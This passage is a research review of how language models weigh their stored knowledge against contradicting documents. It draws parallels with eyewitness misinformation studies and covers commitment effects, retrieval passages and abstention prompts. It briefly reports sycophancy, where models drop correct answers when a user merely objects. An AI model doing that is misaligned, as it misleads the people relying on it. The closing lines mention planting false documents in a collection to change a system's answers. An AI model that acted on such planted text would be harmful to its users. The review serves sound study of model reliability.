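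Within each model, though, the probabilities could be used to improve the answers. Wu and colleagues compared the probability of each closed-book answer with that of the answer given with the document, and kept the answer with the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on questions where at least one of the two sources was right. Because answers copied from a document nearly always have a high probability, Wu and colleagues also tried comparing ranks. They ranked each closed-book answer by probability among all the closed-book answers, did the same for the answers given with documents, and kept whichever answer ranked higher in its own group. This raised accuracy further, to 75.4%.

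The correction cut GPT-4o's adoption of false values by about two-thirds, but it also made the model keep a wrong answer about four times as often when given a correct document. In Llama-3 that error became nine times as common, perhaps because so many of its confident answers were wrong. Adding four related documents to the prompt, without using probabilities, also raised the share of correct answers that GPT-4o kept from 35.5% to 53.5%.

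### Agreement across paraphrases

Another way to measure the strength of a stored answer is to reword the question. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked each model seven paraphrases of every question and grouped the answers that agreed. When they asked Llama2-7B who sings "Mary, Did You Know?", for example, most versions produced Mark Lowry but one produced Brandy Clark. They then calculated:

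S = Σ (Nᵢ/7) × log(Nᵢ/7)

Here Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If all seven answers agree, S is 0, its maximum. If six agree and one differs, S is −0.41, and if all seven differ, it is −1.95. The researchers counted values from −0.25 to 0 as strong memory, so a single differing answer put a question in a lower category.

They tested six models on two sets of questions, one drawn from real Google searches and the other mostly about obscure people and works. Each question came with one sentence stating a false answer, and the model chose between its own answer, the false one and "uncertain". All six models kept their stored answers more often when S was higher. Models also answered the search questions more consistently than the obscure ones, and kept their stored answers more often on them. GPT-4 did so 50.0% of the time on the search questions and 13.3% on the obscure ones, compared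 with 19.5% and 3.3% for ChatGPT.

A model's consistency did not reliably predict how often it kept its own answers compared with other models. Llama3.2-3B gave the least consistent answers of the six but kept its own answers second most often. Claude 3.5 was highly consistent, yet on the search questions it kept its answer only 2.0% of the time and chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time. A confident model can respond to a contradiction by withholding an answer, and comparing only the stored and suggested answers would not show this.

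Consistency did not reliably predict differences between kinds of answer either. ChatGPT answered questions about times and dates more consistently than questions about people, but it kept 9.2% of its stored dates, compared with 24.5% of its stored names. Among the questions about dates, it still kept more consistent answers more often, but the rate rose only from 4.8% in the least consistent group to 10.1% in the most consistent.

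A little more text could still change a strong answer. GPT-4's rate on the search questions fell from 50.0% to 11.3% when two paraphrases followed the false sentence, and to 17.3% when the same sentence appeared three times. On a slightly smaller set of questions, three sentences that added details lowered the rate much less, from 48.8% with a single sentence to 39.9%.

The order of the options could matter more than the strength of the memory. The main experiment always listed the model's own answer first. When Li and colleagues listed the false answer first instead, the share of stored answers that Llama2-7B kept on the obscure questions rose from 0.4% to 59.4%. GPT-4's rate on the search questions hardly changed. The link between consistency and resistance appeared with both orders, so it is more trustworthy than any of the rates.

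### Facts that change

Some facts have more than one answer in the training text because the world changed or because people disagree. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend not to give up their answers about such facts easily, contrary to what one might expect.

They collected 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that change over time and 694 about disputed facts. To estimate how often a fact changes, they counted the edits to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. To find disputed facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for edits that another editor had reversed. They then gave three models with about 7 billion parameters a passage with the original answer and, separately, one with another answer in its place.

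Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78.4% of cases for static facts, 61.0% for changing facts and 63.8% for disputed facts. Mistral and Qwen2 also switched more often for static facts than for changing ones, by 19 and 17 percentage points. Augenstein, one of the researchers, describes how often a fact changes as the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance across the models. This would be a problem for retrieval, since models most need new documents for facts that change.

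But the models did not usually resist by keeping their stored answers. Llama-2 gave the same answer with and without the passage in 6.2% of cases for static facts and 9.4% for changing ones. This 3-point rise is far too small to explain the 17-point drop in switching. Most of the gap must come from replies that changed but still did not match the passage. The passages about changing facts may have been harder to use.

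Without a passage, the models were right only 7% to 13% of the time on static and changing facts, so most of the experiment tested whether a passage could replace a wrong answer or a guess. The number of database edits is also an imperfect measure. Editors may change an entry to correct a mistake even when the fact hasn't changed, and an obscure entry may have no edits because nobody has looked at it.

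### Why the measures disagree

For Llama-2 on the changing facts, Marjanović and colleagues also measured how far a passage shifted the whole distribution of answers the model might give. Semantic entropy, which they calculated by sampling ten answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out they were, had almost no correlation with this shift (0.003). Popularity, estimated from Wikipedia page views, had a correlation of 0.10. The number of edits had the strongest correlation, at −0.27, so answers about facts with more edits tended to shift less, but this explains only about 7% of the variation.

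Each of these measures captures something different:

- Popularity describes how much attention a subject gets, which is a rough guide to how often it appears in training text. A popular subject can still have several conflicting answers, as with the holder of a sporting record that athletes keep breaking.
- Answer probability describes one wording of an answer to one wording of a question. A model that knows the singer can split its probability between "Mark Lowry" and "The singer is Mark Lowry". The average used in ClashEval also differs from the chance of giving the answer. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average (on the log scale) is 0.43, but the chance of producing all three is 0.08.
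- Agreement across paraphrases shows whether an answer survives rewording. A model can agree with itself seven times and be wrong each time, and it can also give an answer seven times when a rival was only slightly less probable each time.
- The number of edits describes the history of a fact's database entry, and is the same for every model.

None of them is stated confidence, because none of these experiments asked the models how sure they were.

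Sampling ten answers to the same question also misses some inconsistencies that paraphrasing reveals. A model might almost always give one answer to one wording and a different answer to another, so semantic entropy would be low for both. The two answers may depend on different parts of the model. *Where Knowledge Collides* traced conflicts between stored facts in four models and found no single mechanism for resolving them. Its results suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts.

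The findings on consistency and semantic entropy conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues measured which answer the model finally gave, while the near-zero correlation is with how far the passage shifted the model. If passages shift confident and unconfident models about equally, confidence will predict the final answer but not the size of the shift. This only partly reconciles the findings, since semantic entropy also poorly predicted which answers changed in DYNAMICQA, perhaps because the models had so few firm answers.

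## Does stating the original answer first protect it?

Several experiments have found that witnesses who recall an event before meeting misinformation about it are more easily misled. This is surprising, because recalling something tends to strengthen the memory of it, and people who have already told someone what they saw would have to contradict themselves to change their account. Stating one's own answer before meeting information that contradicts it is called prior commitment. It is common among witnesses, who often speak to the police soon after a crime, and among language models, whose earlier answers stay in the conversation.

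### Witnesses who commit themselves

Bregman and McAllister reported in 1982 that public commitment made witnesses more resistant to misleading information. But commitment can entrench a false answer. In *The Role of Commitment in Producing Misinformation Effects in Eyewitness Memory*, Schreiber and Sergent (1998) showed people slides of a crime and had them read a narrative containing misinformation. Some then took a recognition test that led them to select the false detail. On a final modified test, which leaves out the false detail, these people usually scored near chance, while the control group scored far above it. Reading the false detail without selecting it did less harm. Schreiber and Sergent proposed that repeatedly retrieving the false detail blocks access to the original.

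Similarly, witnesses who pick the wrong person from a set of mugshots become less likely to recognise the real culprit in a later line-up. Witnesses seem to stick with whichever answer they commit to, so stating the original answer can protect it only if they do so before they encounter the false one.

### Recalling the event first

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, expected an early memory test to make people harder to mislead. In their first experiment, 36 students watched about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant (a hypodermic syringe). The others played Tetris. After 25 minutes of unrelated tasks, everyone listened to a recap that described eight of the 24 details correctly, left eight out and misdescribed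 eight, for example by replacing the syringe with a chloroform rag.

On the final test, the students who had answered the questions earlier were about 20 percentage points more likely to report the false details. Chan and colleagues found about the same increase in 60 older adults. Psychologists now call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

One proposed cause is that the first test helps people learn the false details. After trying to remember how the terrorist knocked out the flight attendant, they pay more attention when the recap mentions it. *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm* (Gordon and Thomas, 2013) found that people who had taken a first test spent longer reading the details in the later narrative. In earlier work by Lane and colleagues, a first test did not increase suggestibility when people wrote down whatever they remembered. They may not have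 mentioned the critical details, in which case the test would not have drawn their attention to those details later.

The other proposed cause is reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while and new information can disrupt it before it settles again. Chan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in a second experiment, in which 48 students reported everything they remembered about each detail, whatever its source. Students who had taken the first test recalled 21 percentage points more of the false details, as the learning account predicts. They recalled the original versions of those details about as often as the other students did (54% and 52%).

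That near-tie is compatible with reconsolidation, because the first test should have improved memory for the originals, as it did by 13 points for details that the recap had left out. The misinformation therefore appears to have cancelled most of the benefit of recalling a detail early. Chan and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that recall had made the memories more vulnerable. A well-learned false detail could also have blocked the original, though they doubt this because students who had not taken the first test showed no interference. Rindal and colleagues later used a modified test and found no increase in suggestibility, which favours blocking over a change to the original memory.

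### Warnings after an early test

If an early test mainly makes the false detail come to mind more easily, a warning should help people ignore it. Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010), in *Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning*, repeated the experiment with 80 students. Before the final test, they told half the students that the recap could not be verified and that answers should come only from the episode. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, used almost the same warning with the film *Rififi*, but waited a day between the film and the first test. In their second experiment, they also waited a day between the misleading narrative and the warning. The table shows how often people reported the false details, in percent.

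| Experiment | No first test, no warning | No first test, warning | First test, no warning | First test, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, all in one session | 30 | 19 | 48 | 20 |
| Wulff and colleagues, warning soon after the narrative | 26 | 22 | 58 | 38 |
| Wulff and colleagues, warning 24 hours after the narrative | 21 | 20 | 51 | 37 |

In the 2010 experiment, the warning removed the harm of early recall and revealed its benefit. Warned students were right about 69% of the misdescribed details if they had taken the first test, and 58% if they had not. Among unwarned students, the first test also raised average confidence in false answers from 58 to 92 out of 100. Among warned students, that average was 63 without the first test and 61 with it.

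Wulff and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their conclusion that warnings stop working after 24 hours. Among people who had taken the first test, the prompt warning cut false reports by 20 points and the late one by 14. In the second experiment, the late warning had no significant overall effect, and its effect did not differ significantly between people who had and had not taken the first test. But the 14-point drop is more than twice its standard error, and the six-point difference between the experiments could easily be chance. The late warning did raise accuracy by less, 5 points rather than 13. Chan, O'Donnell and Manley's 2022 experiments are better evidence that timing matters. In those experiments, a warning given right after the misinformation still helped when the final test came 48 hours later, but a delayed warning did not.

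### Five models and 450 facts

A model's earlier answer stays in its prompt word for word, so it is still available to the model when a contradiction appears. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested what difference this makes with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question had one sentence giving a false answer, chosen at random from answers of the same type as the correct one. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis had directed.

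Each of five models answered every question in four forms:

- The closed-book prompt was the question alone.
- The context-alone prompt was the false sentence followed by the question.
- The reminder prompt was a single message that began "You said", quoted the model's closed-book answer, and continued with "Now:", the false sentence and the question.
- The commitment prompt was a conversation. The user asked the question, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its reply, and the user's next message read "New source disagrees.", followed by the false sentence and the question again.

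The table shows closed-book accuracy and then how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Context alone | Reminder | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |

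All five models gave the false answer less often in the commitment condition than with context alone, but every model still gave it in most cases. Claude's rate fell from 99.1% to 85.1%. DeepSeek's large drop overstates how often it kept its original answer. In the commitment condition, it did so in only about 21% of its replies, and another 25.5% matched neither answer.

The answers the models kept were often wrong, since they had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. With the reminder prompt, Llama gave the false answer less often when its closed-book answer was right (56.6% of cases) than when it was wrong (83.0%). In the other four models, the difference was less than 5 percentage points.

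### Why popular facts resisted more

Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in training. The table again shows how often the model gave the false answer, in percent, for the least and most popular groups.

| Model | Context alone: least popular | Context alone: most popular | Commitment: least popular | Commitment: most popular |
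|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

A fact's popularity made little difference with context alone, except in Llama, but a large difference after commitment in every model except Gemini. (GPT-5.5's rate of 94.6% after commitment is for the least popular facts, although the paper's discussion of safety attributes it to well-known ones.) The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry predicted resistance in DYNAMICQA but not here. Most of these facts never change, so the number of edits probably reflects how active the editors were.

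Jeripity Venkata explains the pattern by proposing three "regimes", or kinds of situation. When a model sees only a document, the outcome depends mainly on how coherent the document is. When the model has also stated its own answer, the document openly competes with that answer, and the outcome depends on how strongly the model has stored it. In the third regime, the task specifies which source to use. Jeripity Venkata puts the swapped names of Longpre and colleagues and the invented passages of Xie and colleagues in the same regime, and attributes their different results to coherence.

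Commitment may not introduce a new process, though. With context alone, most of the rates are so close to 100% that a large effect of popularity could go unnoticed. After commitment, Claude's rates were 95.3% for the least popular facts and 71.7% for the most popular, a difference of 2.1 in log-odds. With context alone, its rate for the most popular facts was 98.7%, so the same difference in log-odds would put the rate for the least popular facts at 99.8%. With 150 questions in each group, that would be hard to distinguish from the 100% that Jeripity Venkata observed.

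Llama's results are more informative because its rates started lower. Popularity made a difference of 1.9 in log-odds with context alone and 1.6 after commitment, so it mattered at least as much before Llama had stated an answer. A simpler explanation is that stating an answer first adds support to the stored one, which lowers the rates enough for differences in strength to show. The three regimes are still useful for showing that the experiments differ in design, but they do not require three different ways of resolving a conflict.

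### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata tested the third regime on 100 of the questions, without any earlier answer in the prompt. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when instructed to use only the document. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

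For the first three models, this change was far larger than the one commitment had produced. Gemini's own earlier answer had almost no effect on its later one, but an instruction could evidently stop it from relying on the document. Popularity mattered here too, since every model gave the false answer less often for the most popular facts than for the least popular. Claude's rate fell from 11.8% to zero. The second instruction combined a warning about errors with a direction about which source to use, so the test cannot show how much the warning contributed.

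### Was it the commitment?

Besides including the model's earlier answer, the commitment prompt differed from the context-alone prompt by repeating the question, splitting the text over two user messages, and stating that a new source disagreed. That statement alone could have lowered the rate by pointing out the conflict, since people who notice a discrepancy resist misinformation better. It could also have raised the rate if the models treated "new" as meaning more up to date. Jeripity Venkata did not test the statement without the earlier answer, so the true commitment effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

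The reminder prompt doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 98.2% of cases with the reminder and 84.0% after commitment. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, and a model may well treat a user's claim about what it said differently from a reply in its own turn. But the reminder prompt also lacked the announcement, so either change could be responsible.

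Some of the false answers were also absurd, because Jeripity Venkata had drawn them at random. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, the American senator. Another named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which was made decades after he died. This absurdity can't by itself explain the effect of commitment, since the same sentences appeared in both conditions. It could explain part of the effect of popularity, because a model that knows more about a subject can more easily tell that an answer is absurd. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence alone, the effect of popularity after commitment shrank by about half on a standard measure of association but remained significant. This was a severe check, because most of those 60 questions involved facts that Llama knew rather than absurd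 answers.

### Hiding the model's own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a much cleaner test. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them another model's answer and that model's accuracy. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree. The first answer stayed visible in half the cases and was replaced with "xx" in the other half, while the rest of the prompt was nearly identical.

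The main tests gave Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions in each condition. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible, a difference of about 2.2 in log-odds. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible. Stating an answer first can therefore protect it, at least on questions like these, even without the announcement in Jeripity Venkata's prompt.

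A second experiment, with a trivial task, showed that Gemma was not just copying the displayed answer. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could do perfectly, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was right. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

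Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave no new evidence about the city's latitude. When its answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after opposing advice 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, whereas supporting advice had about the right effect. Gemma changed most answers in which its initial confidence was below 0.77 even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question.

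After opposing advice, commitment brought Gemma's confidence in its first answer closer to the correct value, but only because it offset the model's excessive sensitivity to criticism. Its average confidence was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Without advice, its confidence was almost exactly right with the answer hidden and 0.21 too high with it visible.

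Witnesses and models may differ here because their memories work differently. After a witness answers the first test, the answer is no longer in front of them, and the main lasting effect may be closer attention to what comes next. A model's answer stays in the prompt as competing text. Reconsolidation has no counterpart in a model, because replying does not change its weights. Closer attention could have one, since a model given the question first can use it when processing the passage. Kumaran and colleagues put the question first in both conditions, so their comparison isolates the effect of the visible answer and does not test the effect of seeing the question early. The closest match to the human experiment would hide the model's answer and vary only whether the question came before the passage as well as after it.

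### Influence on other questions

An earlier answer can also influence replies to different questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's first reply, so that the two conversations differed in a single token, and measured how far this changed the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question. The experiment covered 3,600 question pairs and 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

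Armstrong subtracted the model's internal list of numbers for the answer "No" from its list for "Yes" to get a direction for each question, and found that these directions had a large component in common. Removing this shared component from the model's calculations left at most 17% of the first answer's influence in every model, while removing a random direction left most of it. The parts of the model that respond to the shared component were much less stable. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed their effect, so that "Yes" to the first question could make "Yes" to the second less likely.

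Armstrong chose the first answers, so an answer can affect later ones even if the model did not come up with it. But the main experiment asked models to reply as a random adult taking an opinion survey, and no document contradicted their answers. The experiment shows one way an earlier answer can influence a later one, but it does not show whether the same mechanism protects facts against false passages.

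### When the user objects

Models that keep a visible answer when another model disagrees can still give it up when the user disagrees. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted the same counterargument more often when a user raised it as an objection to their earlier answer than when the prompt showed both answers side by side and asked for a judgement.

This is compatible with the results for Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues varied whether the first answer was visible and kept the challenge the same, whereas *Challenging the Evaluator* kept both answers visible and varied whether the counterargument came as a user's objection. Seeing its own answer can make a model more likely to keep it, even if a user's objection has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The side-by-side format removes both influences. A test of commitment that presents the false claim as the user's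 own view would therefore partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges, which contain no new answer or evidence, made models abandon correct answers, but neither these challenges nor repeating the question led them to fix wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one regressive and the opposite progressive. Jeripity Venkata's rates cannot be divided this way, because every document in the experiment was false and so were many of the models' first answers.

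*Who Flips?* (2026) reports that an argument against a model's answer can be more persuasive when the prompt presents it as the model's own earlier reasoning than when it is anonymous. This fits the idea that models give extra weight to their own words, but here that weight worked against the original answer.

The same tendency can carry mistakes through a long conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined mathematics problems in which the user reveals the details a few at a time. Models often guess at missing details and base later steps on those guesses. Deleting the models' past replies recovered part of the lost accuracy because it removed the early guesses.

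## What happens in retrieval systems?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately made the passage false. In a retrieval system, the retrieved text is often more current than the model's weights, and designers usually want the model to follow the text when the two disagree. But a search returns several passages, many of which only partly address the question. Some contain ordinary errors, such as an outdated figure or a mix-up between two people with the same name.

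### Real documents that correct the model

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by taking questions that a model answered wrongly without a document, then giving it a real document with the right answer. In one example, the model's stored answer was that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the answer in the document was cholera.

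In tests by Kortukov and colleagues, Llama2-7B gave the right answer in 77.0% of cases, kept its old answer in 1.6% and gave some other wrong answer in 21.3%, averaged over six sets of questions. The larger Mixtral-8x7B did about the same. On the two sets that Longpre and colleagues had also used, Llama2-7B kept only 1.4% and 0.8% of its old answers, far below the highest rates they had reported. Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models rarely ignore retrieved documents in practice, though the models they tested are now several generations old.

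Using real documents may explain only part of this difference. Longpre and colleagues tested answers that the model had got right, whereas the answers here were all wrong, and many were probably guesses that the model had no strong tendency to repeat. The results show that misreading the documents was a much bigger problem than keeping the old answer, since Llama2-7B gave a new wrong answer about 13 times as often as it repeated its old one.

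In many of the remaining cases where the model kept its old answer, that answer appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one question was who had been the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay had headlined it, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its old answer, Beyoncé. Depending on the set of questions, the old answer appeared in the document in 5% to 28% of all cases, but in 32% to 88% of the cases where Llama2-7B kept it. Llama2-7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its old answer when the document contained it.

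Such documents may simply be harder to read because they contain a plausible wrong answer, so the researchers also changed the documents. When they removed the first token of the old answer, the models kept that answer less often but usually gave another wrong one. When they added the old answer after the document, with the label "Unrelated text", the share of old answers that Llama2-7B kept on one set of questions rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Some of this could be ordinary copying, since a model might repeat a wrong name that it had never stored. Putting a different wrong name in the same place would show how much of the effect depends on memory.

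The finding matters for retrieval because a document that corrects an error often mentions the error. For example, an article about a new chief executive usually names the previous one.

### What a search actually returns

Every document in that experiment contained the answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined what a search finds without that guarantee. They searched Google and Bing for 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, and kept the passages a ranking program placed highest, along with the fact-checkers' summaries. People then judged whether each of the 5,490 passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. Half took no clear position or contained too little information to settle the claim.

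Conflicts with stored answers were also less common than in artificial material. The answers Llama 3.1 8B gave without evidence conflicted with 58% of the retrieved passages that supported a claim, compared with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a widely used set of one-sentence falsehoods, and 71% of the refuting passages in the set that Xie and colleagues built. Hagström and colleagues describe such conflicts as rare in retrieved text, which does not fit a rate of 58%. That rate excludes passages that took no position and comes from disputed claims, so it may not represent ordinary searches well.

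The researchers then measured how far each passage moved a model towards the passage's own position. The model could answer "True", "False" or "None", and the change for each answer was scaled by the room it had to move:

Δ = (p′ − p) / (1 − p) if the probability rose, or (p′ − p) / p if it fell

Here p is the probability of the answer without the passage and p′ the probability with it. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while that of "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Divided by the largest change possible in each direction, these changes are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. Both count as positive because the passage supports them. "None" stays at 0.1 and contributes zero, so the average is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.37. A score of 1 would mean that the model followed the passage completely, and a negative score would mean that it moved in the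 opposite direction.

Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B followed supporting text strongly and often moved away from refuting text when the passages were artificial. With retrieved passages, they followed supporting text less and rarely moved away from refuting text. Testing only artificial passages would have made both models' responses to supporting and refuting text look much more lopsided than they were with retrieved ones.

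Results from artificial passages might not carry over to retrieved ones for several reasons. The CounterFact passages are short, repeat the claim almost word for word and rarely express doubt. Retrieved passages are longer, hedge more often and are less likely to name everything that the claim names. Researchers also often build artificial passages around one model's stored answers. An experimenter can change one feature of an artificial passage at a time, but in real text, several features occur together. When Hagström and colleagues examined length, reading difficulty, similarity to the claim and references to other sources separately, none predicted well how far a model would follow a retrieved passage.

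The kind of website was a better predictor of whether the models followed a passage. Both followed refuting passages more often when they came from fact-checking sites. This may be because fact-checkers tend to address a claim directly and state a verdict, rather than because of the sites' reputation.

### True passages about something else

A passage can mislead even if everything in it is true. For example, someone might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, and the search might return the correct figure for January 1, 2016. Retrieval is particularly prone to this error because a search ranks text by how closely it matches the question, and a page about the wrong year matches very closely.

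*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared such passages with false ones. The researchers wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct passage, an out-of-scope passage and a false passage. The false passage attached the out-of-scope answer to the year, place or person in the question, so both misleading passages supported the same wrong option. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only the questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. The table shows the average results in percent.

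| Passages in the prompt | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope passage | 29.3 | 56.8 |
| False passage | 75.4 | 18.0 |
| Out-of-scope and correct passages | 0.9 | 98.8 |
| False and correct passages | 21.0 | 77.1 |

OLMo-2-13B raises the out-of-scope average considerably because it chose the wrong answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 16% to 26% for the other five models. The rate also varied with the kind of mismatch. It was 7.6% for one set of questions about the wrong place and 73.6% for questions about a different person or thing with the same name, though these sets also differed in other ways.

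Each question had only five options, so some of the answers that models "knew" were probably lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues checked this on 200 questions by keeping only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The wrong-answer rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false ones. The rates of 29% and 75% therefore overstate how often such passages displace a firm answer, but false passages still do so far more often than out-of-scope ones.

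When asked in a separate prompt whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, the models correctly said that it did not in 62.4% of cases. On questions a model could answer correctly without the passage, it chose the wrong answer 66.1% of the time when it had misjudged whether the passage applied, and still did so 20.3% of the time when it had judged correctly. Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap between spotting a flaw and acting on it.

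A correct passage almost eliminated the effect of an out-of-scope one, which makes sense because the two do not contradict each other. The false passage did contradict the correct one, and the models gave the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. The question came before both passages, so it is unclear whether the first passage had more influence because it came first or because it was closest to the question.

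Evidence from knowledge graphs supports the idea that irrelevant text does little harm when relevant text is also present. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a link between two things, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave models 50 such facts per question. Replacing every fact not needed for the answer with facts about an unrelated subject changed accuracy in four models by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

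But when Canedo also removed the needed facts, accuracy in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. Most of this fall came from losing useful facts. The models still scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without being given any facts, and 0.006 on the others. The replacement facts were unrelated to the question and did not contradict the answer, so this experiment tests distraction rather than conflict.

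### When the prompt says to rely on the documents

Many retrieval systems instruct the model to answer only from the supplied text and to decline if the text is insufficient. This should stop the model from inventing an answer when a search finds nothing, but it protects much less against a passage that contains a wrong answer.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this in three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five passages. In one condition, none of them contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. Setiawan instructed the models in the prompt to abstain if the context did not contain enough information.

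When the passages contained no answer, the models replied to at most 1% of the questions. When they were given the altered passage, they replied to 41.6% on average, and 63% of those replies repeated the planted answer. Setiawan also reports a figure of 59.6%, which pools five procedures, including one whose prompt had no rule about abstaining and two that ran extra checks after the model had answered. Asking the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient hardly helped, and they still replied to 37.8% of the questions.

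These results provide little evidence about whether context overrides stored knowledge, because the models could answer only 12% of the questions without a passage and so usually had no correct answer to override. They had also followed their instructions, which asked whether the passage contained enough information to answer the question. The altered passage did, even though the information was false.

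One of the extra checks did use stored knowledge. It compared the reply with the model's closed-book answer and abstained when the model was fairly confident and the two differed. This reduced replies to 13.3%, but when the passages were correct, it also discarded half of the answers the model would otherwise have got right. Rejecting every disagreement with memory also rejects the corrections that people use retrieval to get.

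Wang and colleagues tried a stricter instruction, which told models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain if these were missing or in conflict. When given an out-of-scope passage, models gave the wrong answer it suggested 15.1% of the time, down from 29.3%. But correct answers also fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained on questions they could have answered from memory. When the only passage was correct, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

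Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, found a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Telling the models to use only the context, rather than also allowing stored knowledge, raised scores by up to 23 points when the context differed from their stored knowledge, but lowered them by up to 17 points when retrieval was ideal. The scores measure whether a model followed its instructions, so a false answer from the context counted as correct if the model had been told to give the context's answer.

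Telling a model to use only the provided facts can also distort research on retrieval. With no facts in the prompt, Canedo's models scored 0.299 when free to use their own knowledge and 0.035 when given this instruction. Canedo first compared models given both the facts and the instruction with models given neither, and concluded that the facts made hard questions harder. With the instruction in both conditions, facts helped on questions that required up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive. Canedo withdrew the original finding.

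### Several passages that disagree

Searches fairly often return passages that contradict each other. Setiawan cites an estimate by Liu and colleagues that about 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. People can also create conflicts deliberately by planting false documents in a collection to change a system's answers.

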